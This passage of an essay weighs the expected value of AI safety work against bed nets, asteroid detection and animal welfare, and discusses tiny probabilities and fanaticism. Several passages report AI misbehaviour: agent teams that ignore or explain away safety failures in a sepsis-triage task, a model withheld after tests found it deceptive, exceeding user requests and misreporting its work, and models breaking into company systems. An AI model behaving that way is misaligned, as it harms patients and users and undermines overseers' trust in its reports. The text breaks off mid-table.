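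Hurford argued that if estimates can be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a treatment that researchers have studied in trials, they could be much worse for work that gets no feedback. He compared speculative causes to a lottery that offers $100 for a $2 ticket but doesn't state the odds. He also expected bias to favour such causes, because people overestimate their control over events and saving the world is more exciting than handing out bed nets. He recommended funding projects that would teach donors something and otherwise giving to proven charities.

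This is a good reason to shrink large estimates, especially when nobody can check the inputs. But Hurford doesn't show that AI safety would rank below bed nets after the correction. An estimate that starts out 10,000 times higher is still 100 times higher after being divided by a hundred. His argument also gives a donor no way to decide whether to divide by a hundred or by a million. He has since become more sympathetic to such work, and went on to run the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

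### What experiments on real models have found

Researchers can now test many safety ideas on commercial models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied why AI agents that behave well alone often behave worse in a group. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In this scenario, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and every missed case is fatal.

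The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They couldn't meet both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed for the safety goal brings the average cost to at least $1,080. How an agent balances the two goals therefore measures how much weight it gives to safety.

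In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught averaged 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, so teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for another two.

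Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have also observed in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did see a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

Giving the agents a group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for dangers to the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system, then put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent, even in runs near the bottom of the range.

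This is the kind of evidence Littman thought was missing. Someone reasoning without experiments would probably have recommended peer review, but the experiment showed that it doesn't reliably work.

The findings are narrow, though. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the paper's authors work, and none of the agents had a goal that conflicted with its team's. The gap also didn't change predictably as models improved. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Good results with this year's models may therefore not carry over to next year's.

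Safety tests have also changed what a company sells. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model also fell short in how it told users about its work.

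The decision suggests that tests can detect bad behaviour and that a company will sometimes act on the results even when doing so hurts its own interests. But it is also evidence of failure, because OpenAI's training had produced a deceptive model. OpenAI reports more success in training models to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. According to its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, new techniques made that model significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol.

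AI safety methods that improve sepsis software or make ChatGPT more candid will lower existential risk only if they also work on far more capable models, which might notice when someone is testing them. How likely they are to work depends partly on whether AGI develops from today's leading models, which rely largely on the two techniques that Littman thought insufficient. Someone who expects it to can treat experiments on today's models as relevant, if imperfect, evidence, but someone who still agrees with Littman that a conceptual breakthrough is missing will learn much less from them.

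### Could the work do harm?

Safety researchers could make things worse by making AI easier to sell. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a researcher who fixes those problems also gives the developer a better product. The remedy for agent teams also makes them easier to sell, because companies that were reluctant to use them now have less reason to hold back. This does harm if AI then spreads faster than people learn to control it.

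Companies would do most of this profitable work anyway, which makes the worry smaller. An altruist who does it adds little benefit or harm. She can probably do more good with work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent tests of their models.

Safety work can also speed up the race to build AGI. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay by someone who had spent two years in the field, gives the example of Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI. That money, millions of dollars, may have helped build one of the companies whose models now worry people. It is hard to say how much it mattered, since OpenAI had other rich backers.

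Even good safety research might persuade a company that it needn't slow down. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until they met stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. If Anthropic is right, safety work has made a pause unnecessary, but if it is wrong, the company sees less reason for caution even though the danger remains.

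A safety-minded company can also work to lower the risk. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic would have to weigh its political spending and safety research against the competition it adds, and I doubt anyone can do this with much precision.

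Crowding out other work is a different kind of harm. If a scientist leaves pandemic research for AI safety, pandemic research suffers, but the risk from AI doesn't rise. A donor who compares AI safety with the best alternative has already counted that loss and shouldn't subtract it again. Crowding out raises the risk from AI only if weak safety work displaces better safety work, for example by taking up the time of the few people who can supervise newcomers.

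Doubt about whether a project helps or harms can reduce its expected value much faster than doubt about whether it has any effect. Suppose a project, if it has any effect, raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand.

| Chance that the project makes a difference | Chance that it helps, if it does | Expected fall in risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 |
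| 2% | 75% | 10 |
| 2% | 60% | 4 |
| 2% | 50% | 0 |
| 2% | 40% | −4 |

If *p* is the chance that the project makes a difference and *q* is the chance that the difference is good, the project's expected value is proportional to *p* × (2*q* − 1), assuming good and bad effects are equally large. A one-in-four chance that the effect is harmful therefore halves the value, as would halving *p*. A small *p* brings the value close to zero, and the value becomes negative if *q* is below one half.

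Enormous stakes can make up for a small chance that more work changes the outcome (*p*). They can't make up for a chance below one half that the change is for the better (*q*), because the trillions of future people at stake multiply the harm as well as the benefit.

The size of the harm also matters. If it is only 30% as large as the benefit, the project with a 60% chance of helping keeps almost half its original value instead of a fifth. But a cautious donor who gave a harm twice the weight of an equal benefit would need *q* to be above two thirds before she funded anything.

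*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that nobody can trace the effects of safety work far enough to know whether they are good, and that a surviving humanity might spread factory farming through space. A commenter pointed out that the essay switches between two positions: that safety work is slightly more likely to help than harm, and that we have no idea which it will do. The second position gives us no more reason to support the work than to oppose it.

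The author admitted to feeling clueless and leaned towards helping people and animals close to home. But even that didn't seem safe, since a child helped after falling off a skateboard could grow up to be a tyrant. This doubt applies to the long-run effects of vaccines as much as to those of AI safety. It is a reason to choose vaccines over AI safety only for someone willing to set those effects aside and count the lives saved soon.

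### How full the field is

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. A similar estimate for 2022 put the numbers at 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The jump in non-technical work is probably misleading, since the newer data show fairly steady growth since 2010 and the older estimate seems to have missed many organisations. The technical workforce has been growing by about 21% a year. If both trends have continued, the field now has around 1,300 people.

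These numbers are rough. They cover people at organisations known for AI safety, so they leave out many academics and Chinese research groups, and they include only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. They also include people at broader institutes who spend little of their time on advanced AI, but the true total is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

With the logarithmic returns described earlier, the next recruit to a field of 1,100 achieves a bit over a third as much as the next recruit to a field of 400. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, at least three times the number who had technical safety jobs a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some leave places empty, which suggests they get too few applicants they consider good enough.

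However, the work to be done is growing too. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, and new companies have begun competing with it. A safety field that grows by a fifth each year could still be falling behind the technology. If so, newcomers are more likely to find useful work than one would guess from the field's headcount alone.

Funding is growing faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, nearly triple what it committed the year before. That faster growth should reduce the value of an additional dollar more than that of an additional capable researcher.

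AI companies' staff could give much more money. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), which cites an estimate that each is worth $3.7 billion. Their pledges would come to about $21 billion, and a funding round under discussion in January would have nearly doubled the company's valuation. NDTV reports Amodei as saying that other employees have pledged shares worth billions, which the company is matching.

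Nobody has promised this money to AI safety. Amodei's letter about the pledge focuses on inequality, and he praises programmes that have saved lives in poor countries. If a tenth of the co-founders' $21 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add about $200 million a year, half of what Manifund counted for the whole field in 2025. Some of the money could come through Coefficient Giving, which now lets outside donors join separate funds for AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving is looking for people who want to give over $250,000 a year.

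A donor deciding when to give might want to give before this money arrives, while her dollars can still help organisations prepare to use it. She might also want to support groups that shouldn't depend on it. For example, an organisation that evaluates Anthropic has a conflict of interest if its main donors own Anthropic shares.

### What a doubling of effort achieves

The most important number in many of these calculations is the share of the risk that each doubling of effort removes, and nobody can measure it directly. A catastrophe would happen at most once, and we can't compare our world with one in which the field stayed small. We can't infer the number from simple trends either, because people have joined the field partly in response to AI becoming more dangerous. Effort and danger could therefore rise together even if all the new researchers were doing good work.

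In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had estimated, for example, how much a $10 million donation to a particular organisation would lower the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could do this with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates are possible, but many of the inputs have to be made up, and different inputs give radically different results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates.

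Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, added that such estimates soon go out of date. A group that works closely with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. By contrast, some of GiveWell's evidence comes from studies that ran for longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Neel Nanda, also replying to Trazzi, suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under a stated set of assumptions about AI. Donors with different assumptions could then use different estimates.

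Evidence can still rule out some values. Garfinkel thought that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's long-term risks in 2018. Growth from 100 people to 1,100 is about three and a half doublings. If each doubling had removed a quarter of the original risk, almost nine tenths of it would now be gone, and few people in the field would claim that. This is a rough check, because the two headcounts use different definitions and some research takes time to reduce risk, but it makes a figure as high as 25% hard to believe.

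A donor can set a tighter limit on how much risk more work would remove by estimating each step separately. Suppose she thinks that doubling technical work would at most halve the rate of dangerous behaviour in tests, that such behaviour accounts for at most a third of the existential risk from AI, and that there is at most an even chance that the improvements carry over to much more capable models. Then a doubling removes at most ½ × ⅓ × ½, or about 8%, of the risk through this route. Policy work would need a separate calculation.

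Researchers can investigate some of these parts. They can record how failure rates change as they put more work into a problem, and check whether methods developed on one generation of models work on the next. Srinivasan and colleagues made a small start on this by trying the same remedies on five models. The organisers of a training programme could find out how much it adds by comparing applicants they barely accepted with those they barely rejected. That would show whether the programme produces more researchers, but not whether those researchers lower the risk.

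It is harder to show that more work would lower the risk on balance, because the benefits have to outweigh the harms. The best evidence may come from cases where research changed what a company did. If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra if the tests had not existed, the tests probably prevented some harm to its users. To credit altruistic funding with that result, a donor would need to know whether the funding paid for any of the research behind the tests, and whether OpenAI would have developed similar tests without it.

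## What it is worth to have some people study unlikely risks

A person can think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and still want somebody to work on preventing it. This position is much more modest than putting AI safety first, and easier to defend.

Many informed people put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at a few percent or less. The chance that one more person's work prevents it is far smaller, perhaps below one in a million. These two probabilities are easy to confuse. Critics who call AI safety a bet on a miracle usually mean that one person's work is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Supporters who reply that 5% is hardly a miracle don't address this, because 5% is the chance of the catastrophe itself.

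### How likely people think a catastrophe is

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on catastrophic risks. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and then gave final estimates. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. This was the widest disagreement of the tournament, and it remained after a long exchange of arguments.

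In a survey published in 2024, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated the chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their median estimate was 5%, and the mean was about 9% because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more.

Neither AI researchers nor superforecasters have expertise that quite fits the problem. The researchers know how the systems work, but most have no record as forecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

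The estimates also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems, and forecasters have sometimes underestimated the pace of progress, as the experts surveyed in spring 2026 did. These are reasons to raise the lowest estimates somewhat, but not to settle on any particular higher figure.

### How many people a sceptic should want

Suppose again that each doubling of the field removes 2% of the risk. With about 1,300 people in the field, the next recruit removes roughly one part in 45,000 of the risk. If the risk is 5%, she lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 900,000 and saves an expected 8,900 or so people now alive. If the risk is 0.38%, she lowers the chance by about one in 12 million and saves an expected 680 or so.

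Whether that is enough depends on how many lives she could save in another career. If a typical recruit could save 300 elsewhere, the field should grow until the next recruit would save only 300 by joining. The table shows how large the field would then be under the 2% assumption and under one ten times less favourable.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Each doubling removes 2% of the risk | Each doubling removes 0.2% |
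|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 2,900 people | 290 people |
| 3% (tournament's experts) | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| 5% (AI researchers) | 38,000 | 3,800 |

In this model the right size of the field is proportional to the risk, so people who disagree about the risk will disagree about how many people should work on AI safety, but not about whether some should. On the less favourable assumption, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.38% would want the field to be less than a quarter of its present size, and someone who puts it at 5% would want it to nearly triple. The sceptic can think the first few hundred people were right to join and still advise a student today to do something else.

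The 300 lives and both rates of return are invented, and a longtermist would multiply every number in the table. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact inputs. Belief in a small risk is enough to justify a small field, and once the field has reached the right size, the next person would do just as much good elsewhere.

### Pascal's mugging

Many people distrust any argument that rests on a one in 12 million chance. Philosophers usually discuss that distrust through a case called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen retells in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension if you hand over a little money. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If you think there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him gets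 you a thousand happy days in expectation, which is well worth the money. If you think the chance is lower, he can make up for it by promising more days.

Hardly anyone thinks you should pay. According to the objection, an argument of the same form therefore can't be a good reason to choose a career.

Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, replies that people routinely buy insurance or take precautions against risks of one in a million, so risks at least that large shouldn't be compared to Pascal's mugging. He leaves open that a chance of one in 10⁶⁰ may need different treatment. By his standard, the danger from AI is far from Pascalian, since even 0.38% is 3,800 times one in a million. The recruit's chance of one in 12 million, however, is somewhat below that threshold.

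*Some thoughts on fanaticism* questions how far everyday precautions support acting on small probabilities. The risk on a single car trip is tiny, but over a lifetime it comes to about one in a hundred, and a seat belt may be worth wearing because of that lifetime risk. A person has only one career, so she can't repeat a bet on an unlikely risk enough times for the small chances to add up in the same way.

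The mugging also offers no evidence for the payoff except the stranger's word, and it is just as easy to imagine a second stranger who would punish you for paying the first. AI safety work mostly avoids this problem. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes a related complaint about people who assign a "nontrivial" probability to astronomically valuable futures without new evidence. This is a serious problem for some longtermist calculations, because a future with enough people in it can outweigh everything else even when its probability is made up. It is less serious for an argument that counts eight billion living people and starts from forecasters' estimates, although the share of the risk that a recruit removes is still a guess.

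### The devil's 50,000 trades

It is surprisingly hard to find a rule that turns the mugger away without also turning down bets that everyone should take. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with a story:

1. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life.
2. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years, which works with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts.
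3. He offers 100 years at 99.8%, then 1,000 years at 99.7%, and so on. Each ticket is worth ten times as many years, and its chance of working is lower by one part in a thousand. Each swap multiplies her expected years by 9.99, so she keeps accepting.
4. After 50,000 swaps, the number of years on her ticket is a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, and the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion. She dies that night.

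There are three things one can say about her:

- She was right to take every swap. This view is *reckless*: it means giving up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of something large enough.
- She should have refused one of the swaps. This view is *timid*: it means that at some point no prize, however enormous, makes up for a very slightly lower chance of getting it.
- Each ticket was better than the one before, but the last wasn't better than the first. This view is *non-transitive*, and it makes "better than" a very odd relation.

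These three answers are the only ones. If she is never timid, a large enough prize will always justify the next small drop in probability, and enough small drops will bring the probability as close to zero as the devil likes. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than a guaranteed year of life.

Timidity is harder to defend than it first looks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose we improve the machine in steps. The first new version saves 10,000 lives when it switches on, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it malfunctions. Each version is plainly better than the one before. After a thousand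 steps, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a number of people more than a thousand digits long, and otherwise saves nobody, which is the exchange the timid person refused.

A reckless person also has a problem, because she would sacrifice any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one. The mugger could exploit her just by promising her eternal life.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) still defends the reckless view, which it calls fanaticism. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain with bed nets or pay for research that has an almost zero chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. By expected value, she should pay for the research, and Wilkinson defends that choice without assuming that expected value is correct. He argues that people who reject fanaticism have to accept something stranger, such as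 letting events in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect, determine which of two options is better today. That can happen if value has a ceiling, because the good a new act can do then depends on how much good the world already contains.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against long shots, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a one in a million chance. But Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some of the arguments for fanaticism succeed only against the less plausible moderate views, while others are just as much of a problem for fanaticism.

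Tarsney (2026) thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes between the extremes. But he argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that people anywhere in that range should usually act as expected value recommends, because they are so uncertain about everything they can't affect. If the welfare of all past people and animals counts, nobody knows the world's total to within billions of lives. Saving one life for certain then adds roughly one in a billion to the chance that the total passes any given level. A project with a better than one in a billion chance of an astronomical gain can therefore add more to that chance at every level, and so look better even to someone who doesn't accept expected value as a rule.

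Tarsney estimates that the chance of a $3,500 donation preventing extinction is close to the threshold at which this argument starts to apply, and he thinks the chance is probably above it. The argument doesn't require people to wear full protective equipment to work in case they are carrying a pathogen that would end humanity, because the chance that doing so would make a difference is too small.

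### Treating tiny chances as zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people will needlessly and almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door". One of his reasons is that we live only once. In a long enough series of bets, rare wins make up for frequent losses, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win when the chance is one in a quadrillion.

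Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people make choices about their own lives. He finds it less convincing in ethics, because many people's choices determine how the world goes. If they all choose by expected value, some of their long shots will succeed.

Anyone who ignores small chances has to decide how small a chance must be to ignore. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day and sensible men ignored it. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

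The table compares these thresholds with the relevant chances. The two figures for donations come from a *Summary* of Kosonen (2023), *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*.

| Event or threshold | Chance: one in |
|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | 260 |
| *Buffon's threshold* | 10,000 |
| *Condorcet's threshold* | 144,768 |
| The next recruit prevents extinction (0.38% risk, 2% per doubling) | 12 million |
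| A $10,000 donation to AI safety prevents extinction | 10 billion |
| *Monton's threshold* | 2 quadrillion |
| A $10,000 donation to asteroid detection prevents extinction | 33 quadrillion |

The danger from AI is too probable to ignore under any of the thresholds. Buffon and Condorcet would tell the recruit to ignore her own chance of preventing it, but Monton's rule gives neither her nor the donor to AI safety a reason to stop. Monton's rule would, however, rule out the donation to asteroid detection.

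A fixed threshold also gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the possibilities. The chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity this century may be well above the threshold, but Kosonen points out that the chance that this happens between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055 is far below it. Someone who considered each hour separately could ignore the whole danger. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues more generally that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable and none should be ignored.

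A more careful version ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the unlikely extremes at each end. Kosonen thinks this version would still take extinction into account, because there is a fair chance of both worse and better outcomes. But a person who follows it can end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

Rounding down is more reasonable when the probability is a guess. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* separates known chances, such as the one in 38 chance that a roulette ball lands on 12, from doubts about whether one's picture of the world is right. The recruit's one in 12 million figure depends on an assumption about what doubling the effort achieves. If she distrusts that assumption, she can reasonably make the number much smaller, but reducing it to zero would mean being sure that the work achieves nothing.

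### A thousand people with one chance in 100,000

Suppose a thousand people each try to avert a disaster that would kill everyone, and each has an independent one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. Together they save 80 million people in expectation, which is about 80,000 each.

If a thousand people each apply Buffon's threshold to their own chance of success, none of them will try. Somebody deciding for the whole group would see a 1% chance of saving the world and send all thousand to work. The people, the work and the danger are the same in both cases, so it seems absurd that the right answer should depend on who decides.

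People who want to keep a threshold could apply it to the group's chance instead of each person's. A commenter on the *Summary* of Kosonen's paper objected that this is hard to justify for anyone who cares only about results. Such a person can't choose what the other 999 people do, so their chances shouldn't affect her decision. Kosonen replies that the case for reducing existential risk holds either way. If there is a good way to count the group's chance, that chance is large enough to matter. If there isn't, ignoring small chances leads to disaster and we should stop doing it. People who use expected value avoid the puzzle, because 80,000 lives is a good reason to act whatever anybody else does.

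One person can run into the same trouble over time. Pruss (2022) thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small chances is that they add up over a long enough run. He suggests that trimming the unlikely extremes, instead of ignoring every improbable outcome, may answer this objection.

The group's combined chance of success also helps distinguish AI safety from a mugging. If a thousand people each pay a mugger whose story has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, their combined chance of a payoff is at most one in a trillion. If doubling the AI safety field removes 2% of the risk of extinction, it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 1,000 for someone who puts that chance at 5%, and by about one in 13,000 for someone who puts it at 0.38%. Buffon would still ignore a chance of one in 13,000, but few governments would if the whole population were at stake.

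### The asteroid comparison

An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in any given century is about one in 1.5 million. Lewis observes that most people are glad somebody is working on this risk. NASA's DART mission, which crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022 to test whether the impact could change the asteroid's path, cost about $325 million.

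Spending on that scale is easy to defend. If such an impact killed all eight billion people, the expected loss would be about 5,300 lives per century, or 53 a year. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used in American road safety, removing the risk would be worth about $370 million a year. Smaller asteroids add to the case because they hit much more often. Ord puts the chance that one between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits Earth at one in 6,000 per century.

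The early searches for large asteroids were well worth doing, but an altruist looking for a cause today should choose something else. A donor who can save a life with bed nets for $4,000 would pay only about $200,000 a year to remove the risk from the largest asteroids. Another dollar spent on searching achieves even less than that figure suggests, because astronomers have already looked for these asteroids and found none on a collision course. Kosonen's figures imply that further detection costs about $40 billion per life saved among people alive today.

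Even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk from AI is 5,700 times the chance of a giant impact in a given century. How AI safety compares with bed nets depends on how much of that risk the money removes. Kosonen starts from a deliberately low 0.1% risk and assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of it. Her assumptions imply that $10,000 saves an average of 0.8 lives among people now alive, compared with 2.5 for bed nets. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, AI safety comes out slightly ahead, with about 3 lives. At the AI researchers' 5%, it saves 40. But if $1 billion removes only 0.1% of the risk, the last two figures fall to 0.3 and 4, and only someone who accepts the researchers' estimate should prefer AI safety to bed nets.

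Astronomers can tell when they have nearly finished searching for large asteroids, because they can estimate how many exist and count the ones they have found. AI safety researchers cannot measure their progress this way, because companies keep building new systems that may fail in new ways. A new recruit is therefore more likely to find useful work in AI safety than in a nearly finished asteroid search, but it is also harder to tell when AI safety has enough people.

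## How AI safety compares with global health, animal welfare and pandemic prevention

Kosonen's comparison of AI safety with bed nets assumes that bed nets will keep doing as much good as they do today. Many people in effective altruism now doubt this because they expect AI to change the world so much, and so soon, that work on malaria, factory farming or nuclear weapons is hardly worth doing. If they are right, AI safety could be the top priority even if work on it achieves very little, because the alternatives would achieve even less.

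### Does AI make other work pointless?

In July 2025, researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to compare causes, published a reply to this claim. They had heard it from potential funders and from people outside AI who had begun to doubt their own projects. Its defenders gave one of three arguments: AI that shares human goals will solve the other problems, AI that doesn't share them will kill everyone, or AI will change so much that it is better to wait and plan afterwards.

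People who expect AI to solve everything are usually thinking of inventions, and the researchers agreed that AI will probably be good at those. But problems often persist even when the needed inventions exist. Excellent HIV drugs are available, for example, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The researchers cited an estimate that this kind of political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

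They suggested asking how many separate things have to go right to solve a problem, whether AI is good at each of them, and whether opponents will have AI too. Malaria looks fairly solvable by these tests, since AI can help design drugs and no industry will use it to oppose that work. Factory farming looks much harder to solve. AI may make cultured meat cheap, but meat companies will also use it to cut costs and protect their market. AI that does what people want may also give them more factory-farmed meat, since most people now buy it.

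The researchers also claimed that building enough cultured-meat plants would take years. A commenter replied that AI could design better plants and that investors could build many at once, and the researchers conceded the point. They thought the real barriers were social and legal, but admitted that very cheap alternatives might change the culture quickly.

Another of their replies was that if AI will solve everything, it will also solve AI safety. I don't think this works, because a method for controlling AGI may be useless if it comes ten years after AGI, whereas a cure for malaria would still be useful then.

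The argument that extinction would make other work irrelevant depends on how likely extinction is. A nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should discount the long-run value of other work by about a tenth, because that work still matters in the other 90% of cases. Only someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should discount most of that value.

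A field that pauses to wait for AI loses its experts and its money, and may have nobody left to advise on what to do once AI has changed the world. Some knowledge will probably still be useful then, such as whether chickens can suffer and what causes it. People design plans for the world as it is, so a large, unpredictable change is more likely to make a plan fail than to improve it. The researchers therefore seem too generous in also arguing that, if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities cancel out and the present plan is still the best guess. But such a change can make AI safety plans fail too, since many of them depend on today's models, companies and laws.

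The researchers thought people were too quick to assume that one technology will make everything else irrelevant. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under a single government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of this happened, and older work on diplomacy and conventional defence kept its value. The example shows that an intelligent person can badly misjudge how completely an invention will change the world, though one failed prediction about nuclear weapons doesn't tell us much about AI.

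A commenter accepted much of this but thought it missed the main argument for AI safety, which is that AI safety could be worth far more than bed nets even if bed nets are worth exactly as much as before. The researchers replied that they had deliberately left that comparison aside and doubted AI would outweigh everything else in general. Their analysis therefore refutes the claim that other work is useless, but it isn't enough for a donor to decide where to give her next dollar.

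Another commenter proposed a milder claim, that AI cuts the value of other work by 50% to 90%. The researchers agreed that some reduction often makes sense but didn't want a blanket figure, because AI makes certain projects more valuable. A discount changes which cause a donor should choose only when the causes are fairly close in value. If AI halves the value of bed nets, for example, this changes the decision only for a donor who had thought AI safety was 50% to 100% as good as bed nets.

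### What AI does to a malaria donation

The table works out the discount on a donation to prevent malaria. The chances and shares in it are only illustrative:

| What happens | Chance | Share of the value that remains | Chance × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in time to matter and goes well | 28.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
| AGI arrives in time and causes a catastrophe | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| AGI doesn't arrive in time | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
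| Total | 100% | | about 74% |

On these figures, the donation loses about a quarter of its value, so if saving a life with bed nets costs $4,000 before the discount, it costs about $5,400 after it.

The 0.2% chance of catastrophe is very low, but raising it doesn't change the result much. If it were 5%, and the chance of no AGI were correspondingly lower, the donation would keep about 69% of its value. Shorter timelines have a larger effect. With a 55% chance that AGI arrives in time and goes well, a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of no AGI, the donation would keep about 46% of its value.

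Bed nets would lose less of their value to AGI than most projects would, because they last only about three years. A net hung in early 2027 will wear out in early 2030. If AGI arrives in early 2029, roughly when Kokotajlo now expects it, the net will already have given two thirds of its protection. Even if the remaining third then lost nine tenths of its value, the net would keep 70% of its total value. The loss would be that large only if AGI started preventing malaria immediately. A project to develop a new vaccine by 2035 would lose far more.

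However, a bed net's short life addresses only the worry that AI will make the net unnecessary. A child who survives malaria in 2027 normally has decades to live, and an AI catastrophe in 2029 would take away almost all of them. But if AGI goes well, she will be alive to enjoy a much richer world, and no later invention could have brought her back if she had died. Therefore, the assumption that only a tenth of the value remains looks too pessimistic for bed nets. It would suit a long research programme better, since AI could repeat the same research in a fraction of the time.

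In these examples, the discount divides the value of bed nets by 1.35, or by a little over 2 on the shorter timelines. That is small compared with the disagreement about AI safety, where Jones's two assumptions give results that differ by a factor of about 2,000.

### Putting the causes on one scale

Comparing AI safety with other causes requires a common unit. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that estimates how many years of healthy human life, or their equivalent, each project produces per $1,000. For health programmes, the main inputs are costs and measured benefits. For animals, the user also has to supply the chance that a species can suffer and how much its suffering counts compared with a human's. For AI and pandemics, the user has to guess how likely a project is to change the risk of catastrophe, in which direction and by how much.

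The table shows the model's results with its default settings. The last column gives each project's lowest value across the different attitudes to risk.

| Project | Expected value | Value under the least favourable attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken welfare | 719 | 221 |
| AI safety megaproject | 154 | −56 |
| Pandemic prevention projects | 132 | 0 |
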